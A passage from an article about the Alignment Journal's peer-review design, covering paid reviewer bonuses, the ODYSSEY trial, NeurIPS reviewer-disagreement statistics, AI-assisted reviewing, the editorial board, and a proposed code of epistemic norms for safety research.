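| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Abstract bonus | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

A reviewer of this paper who spends an extra week turning a standard report into an excellent one gains $500 and loses $100 for the delay. The incentive is weaker for short papers. For a five-page paper, an excellent report earns only $200 more than a standard one, so a two-week delay would cancel the gain.

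The formula depends on an editor's opinion of what counts as excellent. The founders worry that reviewers will dispute that opinion, that editors will favour people they know, and that other academics will see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. Some people can't accept payment, including most government employees and some foreign students. The journal plans to let them direct the money to a charity, which the founders admit is a much weaker incentive.

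Paying reviewers has a clear advantage for newcomers, since an unpaid system that runs out of reviewers may favor authors who can provide them. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for NLP conferences, received about 17,000 submissions in May, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. Under its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), each submission from October must come with somebody qualified to review or oversee other papers. Authors who can't supply such a person enter a lottery for any remaining capacity.

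Some limit was probably necessary, and the organisers plan to mentor people who don't yet qualify. But an outsider without an experienced co-author now needs luck to get a paper reviewed. The Alignment Journal can avoid this while it has donors and few submissions. If submissions grow faster than its budget, its editors will have to reject more papers without review, limit places or find more money.

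### The trial at ODYSSEY

The founders had already tried paid reviews and reviewer-written abstracts on a small scale. ILIAD, a series of alignment conferences, publishes its own proceedings. The first issue contained nine workshop papers. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), the aim was to bridge the gap between the Alignment Forum and academia. The second issue accompanied ODYSSEY, a conference at Lighthaven in August 2025.

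ODYSSEY offered reviewers $200 for a useful report, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing the public abstract. Papers had 2.5 reviewers on average, at about $300 each, plus one abstract, so reviewing each paper cost around $850. In their early findings, the Alignment Journal's founders reported that the abstracts caused very little conflict between authors and reviewers, which the organisers had worried about. They also found that first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to respond in the discussions after the conference.

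The second finding is a problem for the proposed speed bonus, which rewards an early first report. ODYSSEY got prompt first reports without such a bonus, and the delays came later. A bonus for finishing the whole discussion quickly would address those delays more directly. The founders raised this possibility but said the conference's deadlines might explain why the first reports were prompt.

The trial can't show whether payment improves reviews, because every reviewer received the same offer. When the founders described the trial in April 2026, they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought. The evidence for the abstracts is better because readers can inspect them. The three the founders chose as examples are specific and candid, but they may not be typical.

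### When two committees review the same paper

Expert review would be a poor filter if its decisions depended mostly on which experts happened to read a paper. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked independently. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

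The committees disagreed about 203 of the 882 papers, or 23%. They accepted about 22.7% of papers on average. Two committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). So the reviewers did much better than chance, but one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

If each paper had a correct decision, at least one of the two committees must have been wrong whenever they disagreed. Their average error rate was therefore at least 11.5%. It could be much higher, because both committees may also have made the same wrong decision on some papers.

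Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that accepting fewer papers would make the decisions more arbitrary. A simple model shows why. Suppose each committee gives every paper a score, the scores follow a bell curve, and the two committees' scores have a correlation of 0.56. This reproduces the 2021 results. Changing only the acceptance rate then gives:

| Papers accepted | Accepted papers that a second committee would also accept |
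|---|---|
| 50% | 69% |
| 22.7% | 49% |
| 5% | 28% |

Reviewers can often tell a good paper from a bad one, but they find it harder to pick the best of many good papers. This supports the Alignment Journal's idea of a modest bar for acceptance. But its founders also want to give awards to outstanding papers, and choosing a few winners is the kind of decision that a second set of judges would be least likely to repeat. The founders recognise that awards would also let editors hand out most of the prestige through a process that is less transparent and harder to appeal against than ordinary review.

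NeurIPS also has to review many papers at once, which a small journal can avoid. According to NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), the conference had 20,518 reviewers for 21,575 papers that year. If each paper needed four reviews, the average reviewer had to write more than four at about the same time. A journal that waits for the right expert might be more consistent, but nobody has tested whether the Alignment Journal is. Sending 20 papers to a second set of reviewers would cost it about $60,000 and would measure the disagreement rate only to within about 18 percentage points.

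Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on the forums. If two groups of readers voted on the same new posts without seeing each other's votes, they might disagree more often than the NeurIPS committees did. The 2021 results show that one rejection is weak evidence about a paper's quality, but they don't show that votes or personal trust would work better.

### Reviews that a machine could write

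Peer reviewers, like forum authors, can use language models to help them write. LessWrong requires people to write their own words, but the Alignment Journal plans to let authors, reviewers and editors use AI freely. They remain responsible for what they submit, and reviewers must tick a box, visible to everyone in the discussion, disclosing how they used AI. The journal's founders think a ban would be impossible to enforce and probably unwise.

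There is good evidence that AI can help. Another large conference, AAAI-26, gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review, without a score or a recommendation. The Alignment Journal reports that this cost less than $1 per paper and took under a day. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, including spotting technical errors. The AI was weaker at judging novelty and significance, and it overemphasized minor faults. About 47% of reviewers said it had caught problems that people would struggle to find, but 49% said it had missed things people would notice. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation.

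The respondents were self-selected, and authors were more favourable than reviewers and organisers. Still, the results suggest that AI works better as an extra check than as a replacement. A 2025 experiment at another conference, ICLR, used it this way, with a model privately suggesting improvements to more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews. Of the reviewers who got suggestions, 27% revised their reports, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised ones 89% of the time.

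Paying reviewers makes misusing AI more tempting. If a model can write a plausible report for $1, a reviewer could earn $600 for very little work unless an editor noticed. AI could also make peer review look more reliable than it is, because two reviewers who rely on the same model may agree only because they have repeated the same mistake. If both NeurIPS committees had relied on the same model, they might have disagreed about fewer papers without making better decisions.

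The journal plans to offer reviewers a specialised AI report only after they have submitted their own reviews. This keeps the report from influencing their initial opinion, although they may already have asked a chatbot for its opinion before submitting.

Its founders are also building a tool that would point editors to errors they can check themselves before sending a paper out for review. If it proves accurate, it might return flagged papers to their authors automatically. The authors could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any real problem. A newcomer whose paper was wrongly flagged could then easily get it reconsidered, with some extra work.

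### Who the editors are

Assigning expert reviewers won't make the field less insular if they all come from the same circle. The Alignment Journal's eight senior editors have mixed backgrounds. At least four hold university posts, at MIT, Stanford, Toronto and University College London. Others, such as Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate at MIRI, have closer ties to the alignment community. Paul Christiano is one of the journal's seven advisers.

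The journal has financial and institutional ties to the AI safety community. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year, with extra support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The journal's parent organisation also runs an AI safety fellowship, and ODYSSEY took place on Lightcone's campus. A researcher who had fallen out with the community would have reason to look closely at the appeals process, though these ties don't mean the editors will favour friends.

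An adviser acting as ombudsman can hear complaints about senior or managing editors, and the full senior board hears appeals. The board also sets the journal's scope and approves or removes its own members. An author who thinks the whole board undervalues a subject therefore has nobody else to appeal to.

Under the journal's initial scope, editors expect to turn away most work on human–AI interaction, ethics and governance. They also reject benchmark papers, model evaluations without a theoretical advance, and surveys without deep synthesis. The journal would therefore do little for researchers who want more studies with human subjects, and the interpretability review whose co-author couldn't join the Alignment Forum might not pass the editors' first check either. The founders reasonably argue that editors can only oversee work they understand, and they say the scope will change as the board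 grows.

The search for reviewers could do more to connect separate research communities. Standard reviewer-matching software identifies related papers largely from citations, so it can miss the connection between two groups that study the same thing but never cite each other. The Alignment Journal is building a tool that uses what language models have learned about researchers' work to suggest reviewers. Such a tool might have sent early mechanistic interpretability papers to the NLP researchers who already knew the problems with probing. So far, the evidence that the journal's tool works is limited to a few favourable anecdotes.

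### A public standard for evidence

Better reviewers would still need to agree on what counts as good evidence. In July 2026, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a code for this in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Navaie argues that ordinary AI research shows what a system can do on average, while safety research has to show that a system won't fail disastrously even in rare cases or when someone tries to make it fail. That requires stronger evidence than a good benchmark score.

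The code has eight principles:

1. Register hypotheses in advance, and release code, data and models unless doing so would be dangerous.
2. Report failures as well as successes, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest.
3. Claim no more than the evidence supports.
4. Make results reproducible, and have an independent team try to break any major safety claim.
5. Maintain datasets and models so that others can use them.
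6. Publish critical reviews alongside the paper, and reward people who find flaws.
7. Keep an up-to-date record of what remains uncertain.
8. Look for bias, and label speculation clearly.

A reviewer scores a paper from 0 to 2 on each principle, using only what a reader can verify. In a small pilot with a related checklist, Navaie found that nine of ten alignment papers discussed their limitations seriously, four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. A new paper can cite only checks done before its publication, so the last result doesn't rule out later replications. Navaie classified the papers alone, and a larger study with a second person is under way.

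The code would help most where standards are hidden. The student who applied three times to join the Alignment Forum couldn't find out what record would be good enough. With the code, a researcher could score a draft against these principles before submitting it. Published critiques would also make it harder for a close-knit group to ignore objections.

The code would have less effect on who gets attention or funding, since a careful paper can still be on a subject editors don't care about. It could also make entry harder, because a large company can pay an outside team to attack its results, but an independent researcher may not be able to. However, the code applies its requirements in tiers, which could spare smaller projects the heaviest ones. A researcher who adopted the code alone would still be at a disadvantage against people who publish faster with less checking, so Navaie looks to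 institutions to adopt it. The Alignment Journal asks for less. It strongly encourages authors to share code and data, and if they don't, it expects the reviewer's abstract to warn readers.

Scoring papers this way may be more consistent than deciding which ones to accept. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Navaie reports a kappa of 0.79 for scores on eight alignment papers, while the NeurIPS committees' decisions give a kappa of about 0.34. The two figures come from different tasks, and eight papers is a small sample. Reviewers can also agree more easily on whether authors released their code than on whether their idea matters, so a journal that judged papers only on code release could be very consistent and still reject important work.
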